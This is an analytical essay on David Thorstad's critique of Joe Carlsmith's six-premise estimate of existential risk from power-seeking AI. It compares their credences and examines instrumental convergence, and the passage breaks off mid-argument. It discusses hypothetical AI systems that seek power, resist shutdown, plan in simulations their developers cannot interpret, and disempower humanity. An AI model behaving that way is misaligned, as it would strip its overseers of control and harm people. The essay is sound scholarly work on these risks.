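# David Thorstad's critique of Joe Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI

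## The report's six premises and the two estimates

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. One of several arguments for concern is that AI systems might seek power. A system with goals its makers did not intend might seek money, computing capacity or political influence to achieve those goals, and it might resist attempts to switch it off. Enough such systems, if capable enough, could permanently deprive humans of control over their future.

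In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the argument for this risk into six premises, gave each a credence (a degree of belief stated as a probability), and multiplied the credences to get roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He has since raised this estimate.

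David Thorstad, a philosopher then at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, reviewed the draft of Carlsmith's report. He assigned his own probabilities to the same six premises and arrived at 0.00002%, or about one in five million. His estimate is lower than Carlsmith's by a factor of more than 200,000. Because both men assigned a probability to each premise, their estimates can be compared premise by premise to see exactly where they disagree.

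### The draft and its reviewers

Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and did not write the report mainly to defend it. He said he preferred numbers to phrases like "significant risk" because numbers make it easier for people to find out where they disagree. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. He also tried to make the argument rest on fewer assumptions than some earlier versions. It does not assume that AI capabilities will leap ahead overnight, that a single system will come to dominate the world, or that AI systems maximise a mathematical utility function.

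Open Philanthropy then asked outside readers to comment on the report using a form. Leopold Aschenbrenner's copy, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, completed in August 2021, says that short answers were fine and that reviewers could send private remarks separately. Open Philanthropy planned to pass the answers to Carlsmith to help him improve the next version. It asked for rough probabilities on claims it acknowledged were imprecise, and a footnote explained what such a probability might mean in terms of bets. For example, you might be offered a choice between winning $10,000 if Kanye West becomes the next president and winning $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1. If you would choose the die, you think West's chances are below 10%. Carlsmith later added his replies to the reviewers' text, and some were longer than the remarks they answered.

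Twelve reviewers eventually let Carlsmith publish their comments, ten of them under their own names. A table summarises their credences and main objections. Their overall estimates range from Thorstad's, the lowest exact figure, to one of more than 77%. Thorstad says that the top comment about the reviews on the forum LessWrong was for a while from a reader who had guffawed at his estimate and recommended better calibration.

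Thorstad has described himself as fairly sympathetic to the Bayesian picture, on which rational beliefs come in degrees that obey the laws of probability, but he also thinks that stating credences often does harm. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) writes that he arrived in Oxford in 2020 and lists his work on the subject since the review: three posts on Carlsmith's report in a series called "Exaggerating the risks", and a paper on the theorems that are supposed to prove that AI systems will seek power. By February 2025, when he was a guest on Bio(un)ethical, a podcast about ethics in science and medicine, for the episode *David Thorstad*, he was an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University and a senior research affiliate of his old institute.

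### The kind of system at issue

The six premises concern a type of machine that Carlsmith calls an APS system, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He defines each term.

Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and military or business strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense, while a thermostat does not. Strategic awareness means that the system's models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the environment. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the game.

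The capability requirement for an APS system is lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". The system need not be good at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set the requirement low, and he concedes that some systems that meet it would not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price shows a failure of competence, since it was pursuing the objective its designers intended. Carlsmith compares this kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

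Most misaligned behaviour does not affect humanity's long-term future. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should. This could do a lot of harm, but the system does not use hacking to get more computing power or resist when engineers take away its control of the grid. In the more dangerous case, misaligned power-seeking, a system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives.

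How demanding the argument is also depends on the distinction between full and practical alignment. A fully aligned system would never behave in a misaligned way on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe, while a practically aligned system only has to avoid doing so on the inputs it will in fact receive. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very hard to achieve, but his premises are about practical alignment, and about power-seeking in particular, so a flaw that nothing in the real world ever triggers does not count towards the catastrophe.

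### The argument, step by step

With those terms in place the argument runs as follows. By 2070:

1. Timelines: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not engage in misaligned power-seeking in use than to build ones that would, but that are still superficially attractive to deploy.
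4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, causing between them, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

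Alignment Difficulty says that safe systems would be harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy. It could be false because practical alignment turns out to be easy, or because unsafe systems show their faults in testing and nobody wants to deploy them, even if safe ones are hard to build. The damage figure in High-Impact Failures is a marker of seriousness, equal to about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Disempowerment refers to AI systems "in aggregate", so no single system has to take over. Catastrophe is a separate premise because humanity could lose control without everything of value being lost. Someone might expect, for example, that the AI systems that displaced humans would build a good future. Carlsmith leaves open whether humanity should one day choose to share power with AI, but he is concerned here with disempowerment that nobody chose.

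Each credence after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises. Writing P(B | A) for the probability of B given A, the calculation is

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

This is the chain rule of probability, which does not require the premises to be independent. Whoever supplies the numbers must estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's 80% for Incentives is his credence that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems if building them is feasible. He thinks it is 65% likely to be feasible, so his credence in both premises is 52%. To estimate Disempowerment, a reviewer has to imagine a world that has already deployed misaligned systems and suffered a trillion dollars of damage from them, and then judge how likely humanity is to lose control permanently.

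Carlsmith explains his figures briefly. The 65% for Timelines comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on several Open Philanthropy studies. He gives Incentives 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many of the tasks people want done, and leaves 20% for the chance that collections of specialised systems will do those tasks without either. He gives Alignment Difficulty 40% and is unsure in both directions. He gives High-Impact Failures 65%. He thinks early and smaller failures may teach people caution, but many actors will be able to deploy these systems and some will be reckless. He gives Disempowerment 40% because he thinks the situation would look dire by then but be far from settled. He gives Catastrophe 95%, though he says he has not thought about it much.

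The product of the six probabilities is about 5.1%. This covers only futures in which all six premises are true. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for other power-seeking catastrophes, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system purely out of scientific curiosity. When he tried low-end and high-end values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Where the gap comes from

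The table shows Thorstad's credences beside Carlsmith's. The last column is Carlsmith's figure divided by Thorstad's, so a premise with a number above 1 lowers Thorstad's overall estimate relative to Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
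| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.000022% | about 233,000 |

Thorstad thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and slightly more likely that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Those two premises raise his overall estimate a little. It is still tiny because he gave other premises much lower probabilities.

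Nearly all of the gap comes from two premises. Alignment Difficulty contributes a factor of 400 and Disempowerment a factor of 80, for a combined factor of 32,000. The other four premises together contribute a factor of about seven.

Replacing Thorstad's figures with Carlsmith's one at a time shows the same thing. With Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty, Thorstad's estimate rises from 0.000022% to about 0.009%. With Carlsmith's figure for Disempowerment as well, it reaches about 0.7%, not far below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Also using his figure for Incentives gives 2.8%. If Thorstad also accepted the 65% for High-Impact Failures, his estimate would be 6.1%, higher than Carlsmith's because Thorstad gives higher figures for Timelines and Catastrophe.

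If Carlsmith kept all his other credences but took Thorstad's 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty, his 5.1% estimate would fall to about 0.013%. If he took only Thorstad's 0.5% for Disempowerment, it would fall to about 0.06%. So the risk would be far smaller than Carlsmith thought if Thorstad were right about either premise, though the figure of 0.00002% depends on both.

Carlsmith and Thorstad both consider Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment more likely false than true, given the preceding premises. Carlsmith gives each a 40% probability, while Thorstad thinks they are almost certainly false. This difference greatly affects the final estimate because the probabilities are multiplied together. Their figures for Incentives are 60 percentage points apart, which changes the result by a factor of 4. Their figures for Disempowerment are only about 40 points apart but change it by a factor of 80,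 because Thorstad's is so close to zero. Most people would describe both 0.1% and 1% as "very unlikely", but if Thorstad had given Alignment Difficulty 1% instead of 0.1%, his final estimate would have been ten times higher.

The betting test on the reviewers' form gives some sense of how strong these credences are. A bet on Alignment Difficulty would pay out if the premise is true, and would be called off unless APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. At 0.1%, Thorstad should value that bet no more highly than one ticket in a fair lottery with a thousand tickets. His 0.5% for Disempowerment means that if misaligned AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage in their pursuit of power, he would expect humanity to avoid permanent disempowerment 199 times out of 200, compared with 120 times out of 200 for Carlsmith.

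### Thorstad's four complaints

The published summary of Thorstad's review condenses his objections to four. He wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how wide a system's strategic awareness has to be. He asked for more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, including power. He was also sceptical of permanent disempowerment.

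The first two complaints concern the definition of an APS system, so they affect all six premises, each of which is about such systems. If many programs count as planners, APS systems may be easy to build and widely wanted, but it is less obvious that they would behave like the calculating agents in the later premises. Carlsmith himself listed muddiness about these abstractions among his top candidates for ways in which the argument might mislead. Strategic awareness has a similar problem of scope. He says that it comes in degrees and loosely defines it as the ability to answer questions, such as what would happen if humans tried to turn the system off, about as well as a human could. A system might answer that question well and still know little about how to gain power over a government or an army.

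The request for a positive argument bears most directly on Alignment Difficulty. Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting misaligned systems to seek power is that power is, nearly by definition, useful for almost any objective. If that reason is too weak, a system with flawed objectives might misbehave without ever trying to take control, and practical alignment in Carlsmith's sense would be much easier to achieve. But the lack of a good argument for a premise is only a reason not to believe it, while Thorstad's 0.1% estimate means he is nearly certain the premise is false. The summary does not explain how he reached this stronger conclusion.

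Thorstad's fourth complaint is a doubt about what would happen, while in the others he asks for clearer definitions or a better argument. It corresponds to one of his two extreme estimates, the 0.5% for Disempowerment. That premise requires that every earlier safeguard has failed and that humanity then never recovers, and Thorstad did not believe that humanity would never recover.

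## What counts as a planning agent, and whether there are strong incentives to build one

Carlsmith's argument depends on planning and strategic awareness because he is worried about systems that would try to gain power. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. To seek power, a system needs strategic awareness to recognise that more money, computing power or influence would help it, and planning to choose its actions partly for that reason. A system that lacked either could still do harm, like the one that cuts off a town's electricity, but only with the power it already had.

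### How much planning and how much awareness

Carlsmith bases his idea of agentic planning on what a person does when arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree. The person predicts the results of different actions and picks one whose result scores well by some criterion. An AI system counts as a planner, whatever its internal method, if it comes close enough to doing this that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way.

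Many systems could meet this standard. A planner's objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in every situation. It may plan only when somebody gives it a task, and stop when the task is done. Its plans may even concern only its own workings, such as how to divide its computing time among the parts of a problem. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns to play board games and Atari games, and probably some self-driving cars. He was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, and about language models like GPT-3. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not necessarily a planner, because it may not be choosing its words to achieve any objective.

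Requiring strategic awareness excludes MuZero, which models only games, and Carlsmith thinks it excludes self-driving cars too. The system must also use what it knows when it makes plans. A language model that could write a good essay on how coups succeed would not qualify if that knowledge did not affect its choices.

Thorstad asked for more clarity on what "planning" and "awareness" mean, and the definitions affect which premises are easy to believe. Suppose planning just means choosing steps towards a task somebody has set, and awareness just means knowing roughly what would happen if the system had more computing power or if people tried to turn it off. People will almost certainly want systems like that, so Incentives is easy to accept. But it becomes harder to argue that such systems will be difficult to make safe, because a system that books a flight and then stops, for example, has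 little to gain from controlling anything beyond the booking.

If a planning agent must hold ambitious objectives for years and consider every route to power over people, it is easier to see why one with flawed objectives would seek power, but much less clear that a business would want one if a collection of narrower tools could do the same work. A reader who pictures the flight-booking system when judging Incentives and the ambitious one when judging Alignment Difficulty could accept both premises without having a good argument about any one kind of system.

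Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, whose earlier analyses of arguments about AI risk had inspired Carlsmith, gave an example that shows how little the definition requires. A couch potato who considers going to the gym and decides to stay in is a planner, and surely strategically aware too, but few readers would picture this person when they read "strategically aware agentic planner". Garfinkel thought that talk of a system's "objectives" leads people to imagine something single-minded, which makes building a harmless system sound like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and hoping that they balance.

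Carlsmith agreed that the couch potato qualifies as a planning agent. He added that even a couch potato will seek some kinds of power when getting it takes little enough effort, and would probably do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. But he thought the real question was whether anyone could build a system that is just as unthreatening but much better than humans at science, hacking and military strategy. He conceded that people who are very good at science can be like couch potatoes in many respects, so it is not hard to imagine making them better at science without making them seek much more power. On this view, planning alone can be quite harmless, and most of the danger comes from combining it with great capability.

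### Three grounds for Incentives

Carlsmith assumes there will be strong incentives to automate work such as scientific research and engineering. His Incentives claim is that people will have strong reasons to automate it with strategically aware planners, and he gives three grounds for this.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on the usefulness of planning agents. Selling a product, running an experiment and pursuing a military goal all involve choosing actions for their results, often with little room for trial and error. Strategic awareness helps because these tasks also involve other people, who have their own aims and power. A company that wants help outmanoeuvring its competitors will want a system that understands the means of influence available to it.

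The second ground is that the available techniques may favour planners even for tasks that don't require a planner. Many useful tasks have little training data, so it may be more efficient to train one system with a broad picture of the world and adapt it to each task than to build hundreds of separate programs. Carlsmith also noted that training a system on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the system ignorant of its strategic situation.

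Planning may also arise as a by-product of making a system more sophisticated. A program trained only to predict text might start making plans internally because planning improves its predictions, and its designers might be unable to tell.

Carlsmith counts all three as incentives, including the last, which nobody has to intend. He compares this to a market for tables. If people will pay for tables and the cheapest ones to make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay more for fire-resistant ones.

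Carlsmith also gives the case against the premise, drawing heavily on an unpublished list by Garfinkel. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, and perhaps most valuable tasks do not either. Specialised systems may need planning less. Developers could choose other designs because they fear dangerous agents or are morally concerned about systems that might have interests of their own. He also concedes that people have a poor record when they predict that machines will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need.

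### What a credence of 20% denies

Thorstad's estimates of 75% for Timelines and 20% for Incentives imply a 60% chance that people could afford to build APS systems but would have no strong incentive to do so. Under Carlsmith's estimates, that chance is 13%.

Thorstad gave a low figure for Incentives because he thought there would probably be no strong reason to build machines that plan, understand power, and outperform the best humans at something like research or strategy, even though building them would probably be feasible. For that to be true, all three of Carlsmith's grounds have to fail. Planners must have no great advantage in usefulness or cost, and developers must be able to avoid making them by accident. This is most plausible if collections of specialised programs do the work just as well. That could happen, but 80% is a lot of confidence to place in it. The published summary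 of Thorstad's review gives no argument for the figure, and none of the other reviewers who gave a number for Incentives went below 50%.

The vagueness of the definition does not fully explain his figures either. A demanding reading of "planner" would help explain why he gave Incentives 20%, and an undemanding one would help explain why he gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1%, but both figures have to be right on the same reading. Someone could consistently believe that few people would want highly strategic planners and that such planners would be easy to make safe, though they would need a separate argument for each belief.

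Thorstad's later work does not depend on rejecting Incentives. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he lists several other ways to resist Carlsmith's argument. One could question whether such systems are feasible, whether humanity would be disempowered in the relevant sense, or whether a future without humans would be a catastrophe. He then argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He also mentions that it may not be obvious that AI agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising for them, a doubt related to his earlier complaint about planning, but he does not pursue it. Carlsmith's definition requires a planner to have objectives, though not to maximise anything, so the doubt would still apply to part of it.

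### Garfinkel on the role of planning

Garfinkel gave Incentives 80%, the same as Carlsmith, but mainly because of the available techniques. He did not think planning was inherently more useful than learning. AlphaGo chooses moves partly by simulating how the game might continue, and Garfinkel argued that a version without this ability could play just as well after enough practice. Planning is valuable because practice is limited, and a system that cannot try something thousands of times in the real world can try it in a simulation.

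Carlsmith replied that he and Garfinkel were using "planning" differently. Garfinkel meant a process by which a system uses simulations to improve its general way of responding to situations. Carlsmith meant a way of reaching a particular decision by predicting the effects of different actions, whether or not the system responds differently next time. He found it hard to see how a system could do some tasks without planning in this sense, such as landing on a new planet and building a working car from its unfamiliar materials before a deadline.

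Garfinkel and Carlsmith also had different reasons for thinking that planning might be dangerous. Garfinkel imagined a Bond villain who could learn to take over the world only by trial and error, as people learn to ride a bike. Somebody would surely notice his early attempts and stop him. If he could plan, he could make his failed attempts in his head, and an AI system could make them in a simulation that its developers cannot interpret. Carlsmith was more concerned that a planner can notice that power would help it. He said that a system might learn to plan through ordinary trial and error, and then plan something that nobody had rewarded it for doing. If developers could interpret the simulations, Garfinkel's worry would shrink a good deal but Carlsmith's would remain, although developers would have a better chance of catching the plan.

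Garfinkel was also doubtful about the third ground for Incentives. He did not see how planning could emerge in a feedforward network of any size, since such a network passes each input through its layers only once. He thought the most relevant evidence would be models that do dramatically better when given more time to work on a problem. Since 2024 several companies have sold "reasoning" models that do better on hard problems when they can work through more steps before answering. But developers deliberately trained them to do this, so they are better evidence that current techniques favour planning than that planning arises by accident.

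### Modular systems

Carlsmith gives an example of an APS system made of several programs that together form a strategically aware planner, though none of them is one alone. He imagines using them to automate a chief executive's long-term planning. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks.

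Garfinkel thought this might matter more than the report allowed. Thousands of people and many pieces of software developed the International Space Station, and he expected automated engineering to involve a similar division of labour. If so, the danger might come more from how the parts interact than from how developers trained each one. Human institutions would then be a better comparison than human minds, and keeping people involved at key points would be a more promising safeguard. He suggested defining APS systems to exclude loose networks of thousands of models.

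Carlsmith agreed that the abstraction could mislead. Google is an agent in some sense, he wrote, but anyone who predicted its behaviour by imagining a very big human would often go wrong. He was also more optimistic about a world in which only the combined system, and not its individual modules, seeks power. But he warned against concluding that modular systems would have none of the problems he described. If developers need machine learning for basic cognitive tasks, much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside the modules, where it is hard to inspect. He thought modularity mattered only if it made systems easier to understand or control. People could do some of the work in a modular system, but he expected pressure to replace them as they came to slow it down.

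If Carlsmith counts modular systems as APS systems, Incentives is more likely to be true, because a firm that automates its management with a set of specialised programs has built an APS system if the programs are capable enough together. But he and Thorstad both expect some of the systems that then satisfy Incentives to be easier to keep under control.

### Evidence from businesses

In 2021 Carlsmith noted that AI systems then lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, and said this might be a clue about which systems would be economically important. Companies have since begun selling AI agents to businesses, typically language models that can use other software and carry out a task in several steps.

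The market for AI agents is evidence that businesses want systems that can plan, at least modestly. An agent that only works on a task somebody gives it and then stops can still count as a planning agent under Carlsmith's definition. Firms may buy agents for a few years in the hope that they will pay for themselves, but the incentives would not stay strong until 2070 unless they did.

Demand for agents is not direct evidence of demand for the other two parts of the APS definition, advanced capability and strategic awareness. A firm can use an agent to process invoices without wanting one that outperforms the best human strategists. This gap is less serious than it looks, because Incentives already assumes that more capable systems are feasible, and a firm that pays for a mediocre planner would presumably pay more for an excellent one.

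Strategic awareness is harder to assess. Firms do not buy an invoicing agent for its understanding of political power, but an agent built on a language model trained on a large part of the internet may have some of that understanding anyway. Carlsmith's definition requires that the agent use this knowledge when it plans, and we cannot tell whether it does from the fact that firms buy it.

Still, Thorstad's 20% for Incentives now looks too low. Defending it would mean arguing that firms will want planners but can mostly get them without strategic awareness, or that the current demand will fade. But raising the figure would do little to close the gap with Carlsmith. Even if Thorstad were certain of Incentives, his overall estimate would rise only to about 0.00011%, or one in 900,000. The agents that firms are buying also support the premise on its undemanding reading. On that reading, Carlsmith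 still has to show why a system that plans how to finish a task would go on to seek power over people.

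## From the claim that power is useful to the claim that AI systems will seek it

Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with flawed objectives will tend to seek it, whatever the flaw. This is a version of the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad wanted more positive argument for that thesis in 2021 and has pressed the objection ever since. In his view, the usual arguments show that power would be useful to AI systems, but fall far short of showing that they would try to take it from people.

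### Two statements of instrumental convergence

The best-known statement comes from a 2012 paper by Nick Bostrom. In the passage that Thorstad quotes, Bostrom claims that attaining certain things would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He infers that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The list that Carlsmith takes from Bostrom's later book includes staying in existence, protecting one's goals from change, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. All of these would be useful to an agent whether it wanted to cure cancer or make paperclips.

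Carlsmith's own hypothesis covers fewer agents, namely APS systems that are less than fully aligned and whose misaligned behaviour involves strategically aware planning in pursuit of problematic objectives. He thinks that "in general and by default" we should expect misaligned power-seeking from such a system too, on at least some physically possible inputs. The system may never receive one of those inputs.

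Thorstad says the usual arguments for two of Carlsmith's premises rely on instrumental convergence. People defend High-Impact Failures by arguing that agents with many different goals value power, so misaligned systems will seek it. They defend Alignment Difficulty by arguing that it is hard to find a useful goal for which power would not be valuable. Disempowerment requires more, because the systems would have to seek enough power to leave humanity permanently without control. Thorstad says the same of Catastrophe, though that premise assumes disempowerment and concerns only how bad it would be. Timelines and Incentives do not depend on instrumental convergence, because they concern what people will be able to build and have reason to build.

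### Three claims about goals

Thorstad distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's statement, the second inferred from the first. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Several later papers that Thorstad quotes define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, so a reader who accepts the definition can easily think they have also accepted a prediction about behaviour.

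Goal Realization is about goals taken one at a time, but an agent usually has several and has to act on all of them together. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. Since that condition removes every practical reason against the robbery, only his other values stop him. He cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and although he admits that he may bend these scruples from time to time, he says he would not abandon them even for a great gain. Getting from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit therefore requires the further premise that the agent's other values do not outweigh the usefulness of power.

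Goal Pursuit is still too weak for Carlsmith's purposes because it doesn't specify how much power the agents would pursue. Thorstad himself pursues money, in that he wants to be paid every month, but far fewer people seek great power at serious expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people would expect to fail and partly because they find world domination unappealing. His third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things like power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Anyone who defends this claim has to explain why the agents wouldn't stop at some smaller amount of power, and why the harm to humanity wouldn't deter them.

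Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is somewhat stronger than Carlsmith needs. High-Impact Failures requires only that some deployed systems seek power in damaging ways, not that a wide range of intelligent agents would. Disempowerment concerns the systems' combined effect. If thousands of them each took over one company or electrical grid and refused to give it back, people could lose control of their future even if no single system sought to rule the world. But each system would still have to take something from people and keep it against their wishes. That is much closer to robbing a bank than to drawing a salary, so Thorstad's objection still applies.

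### The objection from 2021 to 2026

The published summary of the 2021 review contains only the request for more argument. In his 2023 posts, Thorstad explained what he thought was missing. He renamed Goal Realization "Likelihood of Goal Satisfaction" and considered it nearly trivial for sophisticated agents. He wrote that humans, superhumans, toddlers and toads would all be better able to achieve their goals with more power and resources, but that it does not follow that any of them is disposed to try to disempower humanity. He thought Carlsmith needed to show that artificial agents who know that power would be useful are likely to seek enough of it to disempower everyone. Thorstad complained that Carlsmith had argued mainly for the trivial claim, and said he had so far seen no argument for the more important claim that such agents would seek that much power.

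The toddler and toad examples make instrumental convergence look sillier than it is. Neither a toddler nor a toad could carry out a plan to take over anything, and a toad does not know that there is anything to take over. Carlsmith's hypothesis is about systems with both the ability and the knowledge. Thorstad's bank example is a fairer comparison because it uses an adult human.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad turned to mathematical attempts to prove that AI systems will seek power. By then he was using the name Goal Realization. In his 2026 paper, he sets out all three claims and concludes, more cautiously than in the posts, that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He allows that other arguments might, and he does not argue that the claim is false. A reader could accept everything in the paper and still give Alignment Difficulty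 a credence far above Thorstad's 0.1%.

### What Carlsmith argued in 2021

Carlsmith did more than observe that power is useful. One way to think about power, he says, is as a number of options. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others will, other things equal, do better with more options, because it is more likely that one of them will lead to an outcome it prefers. Strategic awareness lets the agent notice this, and planning lets it act on it.

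He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team any direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the seekers' way into their room. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside. Training can evidently teach agents to take resources even when nobody directly rewards them for it. But these players had no other values that conflicted with taking a ramp, and Carlsmith notes that the researchers were not trying to discourage it. The experiment therefore supports Goal Pursuit for agents that have no reason to forgo a useful resource, whereas the bank example includes such a reason.

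Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, so he accepts that it could have exceptions. For example, a more advanced version of his electrical-grid system might plan cleverly to supply only one town and never consider seeking power. Training might even favour such a system, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they see. He thinks this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was quite capable of recognising. Alternatively, the grid system might consider plans that involve seeking power but score them all very low. He thinks building such a system is probably about as hard as giving it good objectives in general.

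He then considers the objection that humans, who are strategically aware planners, often show little interest in power. He replies that power-seeking depends on the combination of an agent's abilities, objectives and circumstances. Few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the effort rarely pays off, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

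The cheque and bank examples differ in whether anyone is harmed. Picking up the cheque takes almost no effort and, as Carlsmith describes it, hurts nobody. Thorstad would also lose nothing by robbing the bank, since he would get away with it, but the robbery would have victims. Someone can consistently take the cheque and refuse to rob the bank, as most of us probably would. A takeover by AI systems would have victims too, so the robbery is the better analogy for what the systems would be doing. But it is a poor guide to what they would choose unless they share Thorstad's scruples. Carlsmith himself says that many forms of power-seeking would violate ethical constraints that people treat as intrinsically important, and he adds that human power-seeking is dangerous enough even so.

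### Whether it helps to start from misaligned systems

Carlsmith's hypothesis might seem to avoid Thorstad's charge altogether, because it is only about systems whose objectives are already flawed. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has decent values, which a misaligned system may not have. Each premise is also conditional on the earlier ones, so High-Impact Failures already assumes Alignment Difficulty. Thorstad's 2026 paper restates the premises without these conditions, which makes it seem that the argument must establish more about intelligent agents in general than it needs to.

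But a misaligned system can still have objectives that weigh against seeking power. The grid system might wrongly favour one town and also have a strong objective not to deceive anyone. Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behaviour covers small flaws as well as large ones, and he kept it in the shorter version of his argument published in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, a book that Thorstad co-edited. To infer from one flaw that a system will seek power, we also need to know that its other objectives would not prevent it from doing so.

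A footnote in the 2021 report suggests how Carlsmith would answer the bank example. Garfinkel had pointed out that people rarely even consider plans that involve murdering someone, perhaps because others have reinforced the rule against it. Carlsmith replied that in most situations murder doesn't promote people's objectives, partly because they object to murder in itself. Where it does, as perhaps for a sociopath in a violent and lawless place, he would expect people to consider it much more often. Carlsmith is therefore counting a person's scruples among their objectives. If we count Thorstad's scruples the same way, robbing the bank would not promote his objectives, and his refusal to do it is not a counterexample.

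This reply makes the hypothesis harder to prove. "Power would promote the system's objectives" can mean that power would help with at least one of them, or that seeking power would be best by the system's own standards once it has considered all of them. Carlsmith says that power is useful almost by definition, which is plausible on the first reading. But stealing would also help with at least one of Thorstad's objectives, and he doesn't steal. On the second reading, we can expect a rational agent to seek power, but the claim is no longer true by definition. Someone has to show that seeking power would be best by the standards of the flawed systems that companies are likely to build.

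So Thorstad's charge is partly right. Starting from misaligned systems makes it easier to infer that AI systems will seek power from the claim that power is useful, but the inference still needs an argument. Carlsmith partly anticipated this problem, and listed this step too among the places where his abstractions might mislead.

The hypothesis is plausible mainly because it is so weak. It is true of a given system if the system would seek power in a misaligned way in just one physically possible situation. In some possible situations, as with the cheque, a system could easily take power and leave hardly anyone worse off. It would be surprising if a flawed and capable planner resisted in every one of them. But Alignment Difficulty is about the inputs that systems will in fact receive, and the mere possibility of such situations is little evidence about those.

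Carlsmith now accepts most of this. He still considers the hypothesis reasonable, but he has said that his discussion of instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of the report. He says that predicting misaligned power-seeking on actual inputs requires judging how hard it would be to control a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances well enough that seeking power is not the rational choice. He made the same point in a response to Thorstad. The report discusses those difficulties, but he describes that discussion as more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument.

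### What it means to promote a goal

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has raised a related problem for Bostrom's version. As Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, explains, philosophers widely agree that we have an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of our goals. If I want to stay dry, I have a reason to put up my umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument in these terms:

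1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes the goals of such an agent, almost whatever they are.
3. So such an agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources, almost whatever its goals are.

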